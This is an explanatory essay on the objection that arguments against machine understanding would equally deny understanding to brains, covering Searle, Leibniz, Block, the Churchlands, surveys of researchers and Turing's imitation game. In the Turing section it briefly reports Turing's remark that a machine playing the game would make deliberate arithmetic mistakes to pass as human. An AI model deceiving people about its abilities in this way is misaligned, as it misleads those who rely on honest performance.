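# The double standard objection to denying that machines understand

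## What the objection says and the terms it uses

The double standard objection is the charge that an argument against machine understanding would, if it were sound, also show that brains do not understand. It comes up mostly in conversations about language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies train these networks to predict the next piece of a text, and then usually train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. For example, one person says that such a program can't understand what it prints because underneath it only multiplies and adds numbers. Someone else answers that neurons, looked at that closely, only add up signals too, and nobody concludes from this that people understand nothing.

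The objection responds to a habit that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, mockingly calls "justaism". This is the conviction that a language model is "justa" function approximator, or "justa gigantic autocomplete", and that saying so settles the matter. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, borrow the name and argue that anyone who reduces a model to its goal of predicting text must show why the same reduction should not apply to people. Evolution favours whatever leaves descendants, so by parallel reasoning humans are "just next-child producers". A blog essay, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, makes a similar argument about the brain. It says that at the level of description where a language model only predicts the next token (a word or part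 of a word), a person only predicts the next sensation.

### An artificial unit and a simplified neuron

An artificial neural network consists of a great many copies of one small calculation. Each copy, an artificial unit, takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results along with one further number, the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function f:

output = f(weight₁ × input₁ + weight₂ × input₂ + weight₃ × input₃ + bias)

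Suppose the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, the weights are 0.5, −0.3 and 0.4, and the bias is −0.6. The total is 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.3. A common choice of f leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so this unit outputs 0.3. If the third input drops to 0, the total falls to −0.1 and the unit outputs 0. Training adjusts the weights and biases, and a large language model has billions or more of them. The formula contains no term for hamburgers, Paris or any other topic of conversation.

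A neuron, described just as crudely, does much the same. Signals from other neurons push its voltage up or down, and when the voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires and sends a signal onward. The likeness is deliberate. *What is an LLM?*, an introductory blog post, describes neurons that excite or suppress one another and artificial networks as an attempt to simulate this "in an extremely simplified way". But the formula fully describes an artificial unit, while the voltage-and-threshold account leaves out most of a neuron's biology. Anyone who uses this difference to deny that machines understand has to explain what the missing biology contributes to understanding.

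### The denial and its mirror

Written out in steps, the remark about multiplying and adding becomes an argument:

1. Each part of the machine only adds up signals.
2. Adding up signals is not understanding.
3. Whatever consists entirely of parts that do not understand does not itself understand.
4. Therefore the machine does not understand.

The mirror argument replaces the machine with a brain:

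1. Each neuron in a brain only adds up signals.
2. Adding up signals is not understanding.
3. Whatever consists entirely of parts that do not understand does not itself understand.
4. Therefore the brain does not understand.

Only the first premise differs from the original argument. Premises 2 and 3 don't mention machines, so anyone who uses them to deny that a chatbot understands has already accepted them for brains. Almost everyone rejects the conclusion about brains, so they need to reject at least one of the mirror argument's premises. Premise 1 may be false because neurons do more than add. Premise 2 may be false because understanding consists of the right sort of adding in the right arrangement. Premise 3 may commit the fallacy of composition, which means inferring without further grounds that a whole lacks a property because its parts lack it. A denier can keep the original argument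 against machines only by rejecting premise 1 alone, because the original also depends on premises 2 and 3.

Philosophers say that an argument with this defect proves too much. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) makes this complaint cautiously about the claim that systems trained on pattern recognition can't develop genuine understanding, saying that the argument "potentially overgeneralizes".

### Different reasons for denying that machines understand

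People who say that a machine "only adds numbers" may be making quite different arguments, and they often switch between them during a conversation. The argument above, the argument from simple parts, is based on how little each component does. The mirror argument is a direct reply to it.

Another argument against machine understanding is a debunking argument, which explains a system's behaviour without mental states and concludes that there is no reason to ascribe any. Someone with enough patience could account for every word a model prints by following the arithmetic, without mentioning understanding at any step. The argument doesn't depend on the model's parts being simple, only on someone being able to trace what they do. The human counterpart would be a physiologist's account of speech, from the ear through the brain to the tongue. Nobody has a complete one, but Sahlgren and Carlsson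 (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, think a mechanistic explanation of every human action would probably be possible at some basic neurophysiological level, though cumbersome. If a complete mechanical account ruled out understanding in a model, a complete account of human speech would rule it out in people too.

The best-known argument, from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), concerns the formal nature of programs. Searle was responding to claims that a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale understood short stories about restaurants. Given a story in which a customer storms out over a burnt hamburger without paying, the program could answer that the man had not eaten it, although the story didn't include that detail.

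Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese characters to hand back in response to which others, and he recognises the characters only by their shapes. The people outside regard one batch as a story, another as questions about the story, and the characters he hands back as answers, but he doesn't know this. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that his answers read exactly like a native speaker's, though he still understands no Chinese. When they give him stories and questions in English, he answers equally well, and he understands the words. He concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding, because a computer running the Chinese program has nothing that he lacks in the room.

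Many critics reply that the whole room might understand even though the man inside does not. Whether or not they are right, Searle argues that a program consists of rules for handling symbols by shape, and that such rules never supply the symbols' meaning. His argument has little to do with small parts or with mechanism. He accepts that brains are machines and holds that "only a machine could think", provided the machine has the causal powers of a brain, meaning that it can physically produce what brain processes produce. Pointing out that neurons merely add up signals therefore does not at first answer Searle, because he can agree that brains are mechanisms and deny that they understand by running a program.

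To apply the objection to Searle, the objector has to argue that the brain's processes are as meaningless in themselves as the symbols in the Chinese room. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, argued this in 2002, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Chinese Room Argument*. He argued that brains work by changing the concentrations of neurotransmitters, which mean nothing in themselves, so Searle's argument would show that human brains can't understand either. Whether this works depends on whether Searle can say what the chemistry has that the program lacks. Hussain and colleagues expressly exclude Searle's argument from their criticism because it draws a substantive theoretical distinction between form and meaning, unlike the slogans, which rely only on the word "just".

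### Three ways out, and a limit on the objection

A denier faced with the mirror argument can accept its conclusion. Gottfried Leibniz (1646–1716) held a position of this kind. In a passage of the *Monadology*, he imagined a thinking machine enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing on one another and nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz applied this to bodies of flesh as well. He concluded that perception must belong to a simple substance, something without parts, and so not to any machine or compound. His position avoids the double standard, but it implies that no arrangement of matter, brains included, can account for a mind. Most present-day opponents of machine understanding are unwilling to accept that.

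The denier can instead withdraw the argument as it applies to machines. This concedes less than it seems to, since someone who drops the point about adding numbers can still doubt that chatbots understand for other reasons, such as the mistakes chatbots make.

The remaining possibility is to name a relevant difference between brains and machines, meaning one that bears on whether a thing understands. Brains are wet and computers are mostly dry, but that difference doesn't justify denying that machines understand unless someone explains why wetness matters to grasping the meaning of a sentence. Defining understanding as something only humans have doesn't help much either. Hussain and colleagues, who discuss this move in the case of cognition, grant that it is logically valid but find it "unproductively restrictive". They point out that research on animals advanced by extending to other species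 capacities that people had thought uniquely human. More serious candidates for a relevant difference include the brain's causal powers, the complexity of real neurons, and contact with the world outside the text.

Some denials that machines understand apply the same standard to people and machines. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) offers a "semi-formal proof" that language models cannot understand their dialogues, and supports it with a disputable comparison: people could not learn what words mean just by listening to the radio, and a language model only reads text in training.

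Even if the objection succeeds completely, it leaves open whether machines understand, because showing that an argument is bad does not show that its conclusion is false. Searle uses his adding machine as a clear case of something that understands nothing. Someone could defend the adding machine by pointing out that neurons only add things up as well. This reply would be just as good as it is for a language model, but it would give no reason to think that the adding machine understands arithmetic. Any reason to say that one machine understands and another doesn't must come from elsewhere. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge this and make no positive case that language models have cognition. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, look for positive evidence in studies of the models' internal organisation. They argue that such findings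 count for little until someone combines them with a theory of what understanding is.

### Understanding, intentionality and consciousness

Understanding here means grasping what words or situations mean. Sahlgren and Carlsson give the example of someone who is carrying a heavy load towards a door and calls out "door!" A bystander who replies "yes, it is" knows the word and can pick out the object, but has missed the request. A bystander who opens the door has also understood the request. They conclude that there are several kinds of understanding, and that it is a fallacy to treat the word as the name of a single thing that a system either has or lacks. Searle had considered a similar point, but it did not persuade him. He understood English well, French less well, German even less and Chinese not at all, but he thought his argument needed only the clear cases, English and Chinese.

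Intentionality is the property of being about something. A wish for a piece of chocolate is about chocolate, and a thought can be about something that doesn't exist, such as Harry Potter. Despite its name, intentionality has no special connection with doing things on purpose.

Consciousness is felt experience, such as the pain of stepping on something sharp. Writers disagree about whether understanding requires it, and this disagreement underlies much of the dispute over machines. In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) illustrate it with an imaginary chatbot, Z, which excels on every language test anyone will ever devise and, as far as anyone can tell, feels nothing. Readers who say that Z understands mean what Goldstein and Stanovsky call functional understanding, which means performing a task at least as well as a human expert. Readers who say that Z does not understand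 mean conscious understanding, which also requires subjective experience. Searle's 2010 statements of his conclusion mention consciousness and intentionality, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his 1980 argument does not directly support this shift.

The mirror argument also applies if a denier makes the claim about consciousness instead of understanding, because the same premises then imply that brains have no experiences. The denier still has to explain why adding up signals in neurons produces feeling and adding them up in a computer does not.

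### What researchers have said when asked

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, cite a survey from that year as a sign of how deeply the field had split. Respondents said whether they agreed that some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Mitchell and Krakauer report that 51% of 480 people agreed and 49% disagreed. The survey's organisers, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), explain in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* that they received 480 completed forms but restricted their results to the 327 people who had recently co-authored at least two papers at the main venues for natural language processing. The 51% is a share of those who took a side. Agreement with the statement was 61% among respondents in the United States and 31% among those in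 Europe. For models that also learn from images and other data, overall agreement rose to 67%. The organisers deliberately left "understand" undefined, so some people on opposite sides may have disagreed only about what the word means.

A newer survey seems to show that opinion is changing. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, asked 303 researchers from several fields which abilities the language models of the time lacked. Of these, 36% selected understanding and 63% selected consciousness. Højer and colleagues see a change since 2022, but the comparison is loose because the earlier survey asked what some model could do in principle, and its respondents all worked on language. Leaving an ability unselected is also weak evidence that a respondent thought the models had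 it, since 47% did not select embodiment even though ChatGPT has no body. About 71% of the respondents denied that current systems were intelligent.

Philosophers were more doubtful than computer scientists on the related question of whether language models know anything. In the survey for *Defining Knowledge* (2024), 54% of philosophers said that the models of the time did not and 11% said that they did, compared with 31% and 34% of computer scientists. More respondents said that such models could know things in theory, including 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists. The survey predates the models of 2026.

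## Whether a whole can understand if none of its parts do

The argument from simple parts needs its third premise, that anything made entirely of parts that do not understand does not understand either. People who use the argument seldom state this premise, perhaps because it sounds like common sense. But people understand things, so if the premise is true, some part of a person must understand too, and some part of that part, and so on down to something that has no parts. Anyone who accepts the premise, and also thinks that people are made of cells and cells of molecules, should conclude that when a person understands English, a molecule or something smaller in that person understands too.

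### Mass and liquidity

Some inferences from parts to wholes are sound. If no part of a parcel has mass, the parcel has no mass, however it is packed, because a thing's mass is very nearly the sum of the masses of its parts.

No single molecule of water is liquid. Water is liquid at room temperature because its molecules cling together loosely enough to slide past one another, which lets it pour and spread. Below freezing, the same molecules lock into a rigid lattice, and the water is solid. Someone who argued that the water in a glass isn't liquid because no molecule in it is liquid would commit the fallacy of composition.

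Understanding, like liquidity and unlike mass, seems to depend on how the parts are arranged. If a surgeon could disconnect all the neurons in a brain and rejoin them at random, the brain would weigh the same but its owner would understand nothing. Searle (1986), in *Minds Brains and Science*, compares mental states in general to liquidity. He can't reach into a glass of water, pull out a molecule and say "This one's wet". Likewise, he says, nobody can say of a particular neuron that it is thirsty or in pain, although a whole brain can be both.

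A whole can also have abilities that none of its parts have. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, the philosopher Ned Block describes a computer with only two built-in instructions. One adds 1 to a stored number. The other subtracts 1 or, if the number is already 0, sends the computer to a different line of its program. Neither instruction multiplies, but a program can multiply 4 by 3 by adding 1 four times, subtracting 1 from a counter that started at 3, and repeating until the counter reaches 0. Programs that combine the same two instructions can also solve differential equations or prepare a payroll. If understanding a sentence is an ability of this kind, though far more complicated, the simplicity of the parts doesn't rule it out. The example helps less if understanding also requires felt experience, because nobody knows how to produce experience by adding and subtracting.

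Critics of Searle's comparison say that it hides this problem. Willard, in *Non-Reductive and Non-Eliminative Physicalism?*, complains that there is a pretty good story about how molecules produce liquidity, while for the brain and consciousness "there is just no story at all", only some crude correlations. McGinn, in *Searle on Mind and Brain*, accepts that the mind is an aspect of the brain but questions whether it stands to neurons as liquidity stands to molecules. Searle answers that life once looked just as mysterious. Many biologists thought that living matter must contain an extra ingredient, a vital force, but the idea lost its appeal as they came to understand the processes involved. He expects the same to happen with consciousness.

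Willard is right that no one can yet work out from the behaviour of neurons that their owner understands English, whereas a physicist who knew how water molecules move could work out that water pours. But people understand English whether or not anyone can explain how, so the lack of an explanation is no defence of the premise about parts. It does make it hard to tell which other arrangements of simple parts understand anything, which is as much a problem for people who say a machine understands as for people who deny it.

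### Leibniz's mill

Leibniz turned a similar gap in explanation into an argument. It occupies one short paragraph, section 17 of the *Monadology*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in full. In steps, it goes like this:

1. Nobody can explain perception, or anything that depends on it, by the shapes and movements of bodies.
2. Suppose, all the same, that someone built a machine that could think, feel and perceive.
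3. Enlarge the machine, keeping its proportions, until a visitor can walk inside as if into a mill.
4. The visitor will find parts that push on one another, and nothing that would explain a perception.
5. Therefore perception belongs to a simple substance, and not to a compound or a machine.

Step 3 enlarges the mechanism without changing how it works, so the visitor can inspect every part. Nobody can then say that the perception is somewhere too small to see.

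This is a better argument than the bare premise about parts. Leibniz says that all the wheels and their movements, taken together, would leave perception unexplained. He doesn't infer that the machine perceives nothing from the fact that no single wheel does. But to reach step 5, he has to assume that shapes and movements can't produce what they can't explain, and the visit to the mill doesn't support that assumption.

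The visitor might not even recognise an explanation of perception when looking at one. Someone inside an enlarged drop of water would see molecules jostling and nothing that looked wet. To find the liquidity, they would need to know what liquidity is and have a theory of how the jostling adds up to it. A visitor to an ordinary mill can see how the wheels produce flour because everyone knows what milling is, but nobody has an equally clear idea of what perceiving is.

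Leibniz's mill argument applies just as well to a brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests enlarging one until a person could walk between the neurons, where they would see at most squirts of neurotransmitter. Leibniz would have welcomed the example, since later in the *Monadology* he calls the body of a living thing a kind of divine machine. Someone who uses the mill today to argue that a data centre can't understand, but believes that brain tissue can, needs a reason to think that squirts of neurotransmitter explain understanding better than wheels pushing one another do, and Leibniz doesn't supply one.

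### The man who memorises the room

The Chinese room resembles the mill, except that the visitor, Searle, does the work himself. Defenders of what he calls the systems reply grant that he understands no Chinese. But they say he is only one part of a system that also includes the ledger of rules, the scratch paper and the files of Chinese symbols, and that the whole system understands the stories. His counterpart in a computer is the central processor, and they never claimed that the processor understands Chinese on its own.

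Searle says he is embarrassed to have to answer this, because he finds it incredible that adding some bits of paper to a man who doesn't understand Chinese could produce something that does. In his answer, he supposes that the man memorises the rules and the files, does all the calculations in his head, and leaves the room to work outdoors. The whole system is now inside the man, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't either, because it is just a part of him.

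This conclusion depends on inferring what is true of a part (the system the man has memorised) from what is true of the whole (the man), which is no safer than inferring from parts to wholes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply by the philosopher Jack Copeland, who gives the example of catching a cricket ball. Modules in the brain solve the tensor equations needed for the catch, yet plenty of good fielders couldn't solve a tensor equation on paper. Something in Searle's head might likewise understand Chinese although Searle doesn't.

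Searle had considered a version of this, on which the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replies that the two are not remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that the word "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese subsystem knows only which squiggles follow which. The man certainly knows no more than that about Chinese, but the two sides disagree about whether the subsystem does, so Searle can't assume that it doesn't.

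Block and the philosopher David Cole think that the man who memorises the rules would be more like a case of multiple personality, with two people in one head. Schank's program could answer only a few questions about what other people did in restaurants, but Cole argues that a program that passed for a native speaker would have to answer questions like "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies wouldn't give Searle's height or breakfast. They would express memories and opinions that came from the program and that Searle knew nothing about. So if anyone understands the Chinese, it is someone other than Searle.

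Cole adds that the same program might also answer questions in Korean, with answers that seem to come from a different person who denies knowing any Chinese. A single mind can't both know Chinese and not know it, so there would have to be two minds, and neither could be the mind of the man running the program. The physicist Roger Penrose, who largely agrees with Searle, finds it very implausible that a man could bring about a disembodied understanding by following rules and never notice it in his own consciousness.

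Cole's argument identifies who would understand Chinese if anyone did, but leaves open whether anyone does. Searle says the only reason to believe in a second mind is that the answers are right, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough. He also says the systems reply would attribute understanding to far too many things. His stomach, for example, processes information at some level of description, but nobody thinks it understands anything.

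That is a fair complaint against someone who thinks that every system that processes information understands. But defenders of the systems reply can make the weaker claim that the man's ignorance doesn't show what the system understands, and they are right. Searle then has to rely on his general thesis that rules for handling symbols by shape never supply a meaning. That thesis is about programs, and it would apply equally to a machine with one complicated part and a machine with a billion simple ones.

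### Crowds in place of neurons

Other thought experiments replace the man with a crowd, so that each person does very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an early one, Anatoly Dneprov's story "The Game" (1961), in which 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours in a stadium. Each student receives binary numbers from someone nearby, does a small calculation and passes on the result. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking isn't thinking. But the story only shows that no student understood the sentence while calculating. To reach the hero's conclusion, a reader has to add the premise that a whole can't understand if none of its parts do.

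In 1990, Searle challenged the idea that networks of simple units working in parallel might understand where ordinary programs did not. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains, he imagined a gymnasium of English speakers who each followed a small share of the rules and together produced perfect Chinese. He thought it obvious that they did not understand Chinese, individually or collectively. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland replied in *Could a Machine Think?* that the individuals' ignorance was irrelevant, since "no neuron in my brain understands English, although my whole brain does".

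The Churchlands also worked out how many people Searle would need. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with over 10³ connections on average, or about 10¹⁴ connections in all. With one person for each neuron and a fast-running child for each connection, Searle would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. If those people copied every pathway faithfully, the Churchlands think the result would be a large, slow, oddly made brain, and that the default assumption should be that it thinks. They don't claim to know this, because their theory of how brains work might be wrong. They also agree with Searle that his original room doesn't understand Chinese. Their remark about neurons removes one reason for denying that the crowd understands, but they don't treat it as proof that the crowd does.

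Block had made the case against crowds more forcefully in 1978. His target was functionalism, the view that something is a pain or a belief because of what it does, whatever it consists of. He imagines a complete table for one person's mind. For every state and input, it lists what the person does and which state comes next. Block gives each of the billion people then living in China a two-way radio and a single entry from the table. Satellites display a letter for the current state, and an artificial body sends in signals from its senses. When the display shows G and a certain signal arrives, the citizen with the matching entry radios a certain command to the body and changes the display to M. Everyone else waits until their own entry applies. Many retellings change the story so that each citizen imitates a neuron.

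For an hour, the nation and the body go through the same states as the person they are simulating. If that person has a headache, functionalism implies that China and the artificial body together do too. Block finds this absurd and thinks functionalists need to give a good reason to believe it.

Many readers share his reaction, but the simplicity of the parts can't explain it, because the parts are people, who understand a great deal. Block wonders whether the trouble is that the parts have minds of their own, and he tests this with another story. Tiny aliens build spaceships the size of electrons and protons and fly them to imitate ordinary matter. After a few years of eating and breathing this matter, a colonist consists mainly of spaceships. Block doesn't think this would make the colonist any less able to think or feel pain. He decides that the important factor seems to be how the minds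 of the parts contribute to the working of the whole.

Block also raises the double standard objection against himself. A brain doesn't look like a promising place for feelings either, and he asks whether "a hunk of quivering gray stuff" is any more suitable than a crowd of little men. He answers that people know they have both brains and experiences, so they know that brains can have experiences, however unlikely it looks. Nobody knows anything comparable about the crowd. He adds that its designers built the crowd to mimic a person, so its winces can be explained without supposing that it feels pain, whereas nobody designed people to mimic anything.

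These differences between brains and crowds are real, but they are differences in the evidence, so they justify being less sure that the crowd has feelings without showing that it has none. Block's doubts also mainly concern felt experience. He concedes that if a crowd reproduced human psychology in full scientific detail, there would be a good case that it had beliefs and memories. If one of the little men has stored the right sentence in the right place, there may be reason to say that the system remembers the sentence's content. So someone who thinks that understanding doesn't require felt experience can accept most of Block's claims about the crowd and still allow that it understands a conversation.

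The Churchlands also challenged Block over the number of people his example would need. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports their claim that representing the complexity of a mind in Block's way would take at least 10 to the power of 30 million little men. This is far more than the gymnasium needs, because a table must have a separate entry for every combination of state and input. A hundred million sensory cells, each either on or off, already allow roughly 10 to the power of 30 million combinations. Block replies that his argument requires only that such a crowd be possible in principle. He also dismisses the complaint that it would be too slow, since people might one day meet intelligent creatures whose conversations they could follow only through time-lapse photography. Even so, the number weakens the intuition that the crowd has no mind, because a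 reader who feels sure of this is probably picturing a very large country, which would have far too few people.

Cole gives another reason to distrust the intuition. He imagines that each of his own neurons is conscious and fully aware of what it does, which is to receive neurotransmitter and release some to its neighbours. Such neurons would find it hard to believe that together they produce someone who understands English, even though Cole does.

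Block is just as critical of theories that make the opposite mistake. He calls a theory liberal if it ascribes minds to things that lack them, and chauvinist if it denies minds to things that have them. He imagines that people meet Martians, trade with them, watch their films and read their philosophy journals, and then discover that Martian minds work on quite different internal principles from human ones. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny on that ground that the Martians think or enjoy anything. A theory that reserves minds for human biology therefore needs an argument for doing so.

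Block himself has looked for one. He suggested in 1978 that felt experience might depend on the brain's physiology or chemistry. SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post, describes his more recent suggestion that the brain's chemical signalling could be crucial. Chemical signals let neurons inhibit one another, but Block admits that some electrical connections do too.

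### Whether only whole people understand

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker would reject the Churchlands' sentence for a different reason. They think only people understand English, not brains. Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, accuse many neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy", which means ascribing to a part what makes sense only of the whole. For example, a clock keeps time, but the parts inside it don't. Similarly, they argue that a person needs a working brain to think, see and know things, but the brain itself does none of these. They quote Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that only a human being, or something that resembles and behaves like a living one, can see or be blind.

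The mirror argument challenges Bennett and Hacker once the objector changes "brain" to "person". They can accept its original conclusion, that the brain does not understand, because they never thought that brains did. But a person consists of cells, and no cell understands English, so the premise about parts implies that the person doesn't understand English either. Bennett and Hacker have to reject that premise, and their own examples show why they should. They describe keeping time as a wholly mechanical process, yet a clock keeps time although none of its parts do.

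If Bennett and Hacker are right, people should ask whether a whole machine understands, such as a robot or whatever is taking part in a conversation, rather than whether a chip or an artificial unit does. They deny that computers understand, but for a separate reason, since they say that ascribing thoughts to a computer is a mistake but not a mereological fallacy. They think calculating requires grasping concepts, knowing rules and understanding operations, and that computers can't do this and merely produce the results of calculations, as slide rules do. They would say the same of Block's two-instruction computer. But whether a computer could ever grasp a concept is the question in dispute, and the comparison with slide rules doesn't help to answer it, because a slide rule, unlike some computers, can't respond when someone asks it to explain its answer.

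Bennett and Hacker's discussion of behaviour is more useful. They say it makes no sense to ascribe thought to a chair or an oyster, because nothing would count as a chair behaving thoughtfully. A little girl, however, can believe in a rudimentary way that her father is a doctor, because she says so and, when someone asks where the doctor is, says "In there" and points to his office. By this standard, a chatbot that answers questions is like the girl in a way that a chair isn't, although it can't walk to the sofa to look for the cat, another of their examples of childish belief. Wittgenstein's words "behaves like" don't exclude a machine that could do both. To exclude it, Bennett and Hacker would have to say what is missing from its behaviour, or why a machine's behaviour doesn't count. They would then be proposing a relevant difference between people and machines, and the fact that brains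 are only parts of people would no longer help them.

### Arguments from parts that survive

Searle can't use the premise that a whole understands only if some of its parts do, because he thinks that brains have mental states and single neurons don't. He also doesn't need it, since his argument against computers is about programs. People who cite the Chinese room to support the remark that a model "only adds numbers" are often combining his argument with an argument about parts that he would have to reject.

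Someone who denies that machines understand can still use Leibniz's argument if they are willing to say that no arrangement of matter understands anything. They can instead make the more modest claim that these particular parts, arranged in this particular way, don't understand. Nobody objects to that claim about a heap of unconnected neurons.

The Churchlands argued along these lines about the rule-following programs of their day. Those programs took far longer than a living creature to recognise an object, although signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain. The Churchlands blamed the programs' design, which carried out steps one after another, while a brain processes signals along millions of pathways at once. They expected more from machines with many simple units working in parallel, and today's language models are networks of that general kind. An argument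 like theirs applies the same test to brains and machines, but anyone using it must make the case again for each new design.

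## Turing's answer to the argument from consciousness

The double standard objection is older than language models. Alan Turing, the mathematician who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer, gave a famous version of it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950, *Mind*, volume 59). He was replying to a neurosurgeon who thought that no machine could equal a brain unless it had feelings. Most of the reply is about how anyone can tell that somebody else is thinking, not about neurons or simple parts.

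### Jefferson's sonnet

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson was a professor at the University of Manchester, where Turing also worked. He addressed the Royal College of Surgeons on 9 June 1949 to mark receiving its Lister Medal, according to Crosthwaite (2011) in *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters*. The British Medical Journal published the lecture as *The mind of mechanical man*. In a 1960 postscript, Jefferson called it "a protest against jumping to conclusions" about the new electronic computers.

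Jefferson said he would not agree "that machine equals brain" until a machine could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". The machine would also have to know that it had written the sonnet. He didn't believe any mechanism could enjoy flattery, or feel grief when its valves (the glass tubes that early computers used as switches) fused. A machine might signal such feelings artificially, but he dismissed that as "an easy contrivance".

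The Times reported Jefferson's lecture the next day under the headline "No mind for mechanical man", and its reporter asked the computing laboratory at Manchester for a reply. *Can machines think?*, by Gonçalves, quotes Turing's response. He saw no reason why a machine shouldn't eventually compete on equal terms in any field of the human intellect, and he didn't think "you can even draw the line about sonnets". He added that the comparison was a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet by a machine. The British Medical Journal commented that Turing probably didn't mean this too seriously, and Jefferson still remembered the joke eleven years later.

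The university's philosophers held seminars on minds and computing machines that October and December. Jefferson later recalled that Turing came to dinner after one of them. Turing owned an offprint of Jefferson's lecture, and Gonçalves reports that he marked two passages in pencil: the demand for a sonnet and a passage about the philosopher René Descartes, who had proposed in 1637 that conversation could distinguish people from machines. Turing used both in his paper.

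### The imitation game

Turing thought the question whether machines can think was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and he replaced it with a question about a game. An interrogator questions a man and a woman in another room by teleprinter and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part. Later in the paper, the machine's opponent is a man. On the usual reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* adopts, the machine tries to pass for a human being and competes with a person of either sex.

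The players type their answers so that the interrogator can't see or hear them. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in beauty competitions, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. He treated looks and voices as irrelevant to thinking, and few people would disagree. But the arrangement also hides how each player works, and someone who says that a machine only adds numbers thinks the interrogator ought to see this.

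In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland. The player answers: "Count me out on this one. I never could write poetry." Most people would say much the same, and nobody concludes that they can't think. Taken literally, Jefferson's demand for a sonnet is stricter than what people ask of one another, although he cared less about the verse than about the feelings behind it. The interrogator also asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about half a minute the player gives 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing doesn't comment on the slip, but he says later that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, since its accuracy would otherwise give it away.

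Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Programs fell far short of this in 2000, but some language models have since met the standard.

### The polite convention

Jefferson could reply that a machine might win the game and still feel nothing. Turing calls this the argument from consciousness, and his answer goes roughly as follows:

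1. On the most extreme form of Jefferson's view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking.
2. By the same standard, the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man.
3. This is solipsism, the view that a person can be sure of no mind except their own.
4. Hardly anyone is willing to be a solipsist. People take it that others think, although they have never been anyone else.
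5. So a critic who rejects solipsism should drop the demand in step 1, and accept for machines the kind of test that people use on each other.

Turing concedes that solipsism may be the most logical view to hold, but he says it makes communication difficult. A will believe that A thinks and B does not, and B will believe the reverse. Instead of arguing about this for ever, Turing writes, "it is usual to have the polite convention that everyone thinks". He also points out that someone who became the machine could describe its feelings to the world, but on the solipsist view nobody else would be justified in taking any notice.

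Unlike the mirror argument, which applies an argument about a machine's parts to a brain, Turing's reply applies a demand for proof to a person. He doesn't conclude that any machine thinks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would be satisfied if people agreed that they might have as much reason to suppose that machines think as that other people do.

Turing answers other critics in a similar way. Results in mathematical logic show that, for any given computer, there are questions it can't answer correctly, and some people took this to prove that human minds are superior. He replies that they have only stated, without any proof, that the human intellect has no such limits. Others said that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asks who can be certain that their own original work was not simply "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

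Turing's reply about solipsism addresses only the "most extreme form" of the argument, which he says he is sure Jefferson doesn't hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several ideas in Jefferson's passage, including that only the machine itself could be certain that it thinks, that a mind has to be aware of itself, and that no one can think without having desires and emotions. Showing that solipsism is unattractive doesn't refute the last two. Turing could accept them and claim that a computer might also have self-awareness and emotions, but he would then need evidence that it had them.

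### The examination on the sonnet

Turing illustrates the evidence he has in mind with an imagined oral examination, or viva voce, in which the machine discusses its sonnet. This is the imitation game without the human competitor. He says examiners often use it to discover whether someone "really understands something" or has only learnt it "parrot fashion".

The sonnet begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The line is Shakespeare's, so the machine would deserve little credit for printing it. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan, because the line would be a syllable short. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, but the machine says that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner then gets it to agree that Mr Pickwick, Charles Dickens's genial hero, reminds it of Christmas "in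 a way". Christmas is a winter's day, the examiner says, and Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine replies that the examiner can't be serious, because "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

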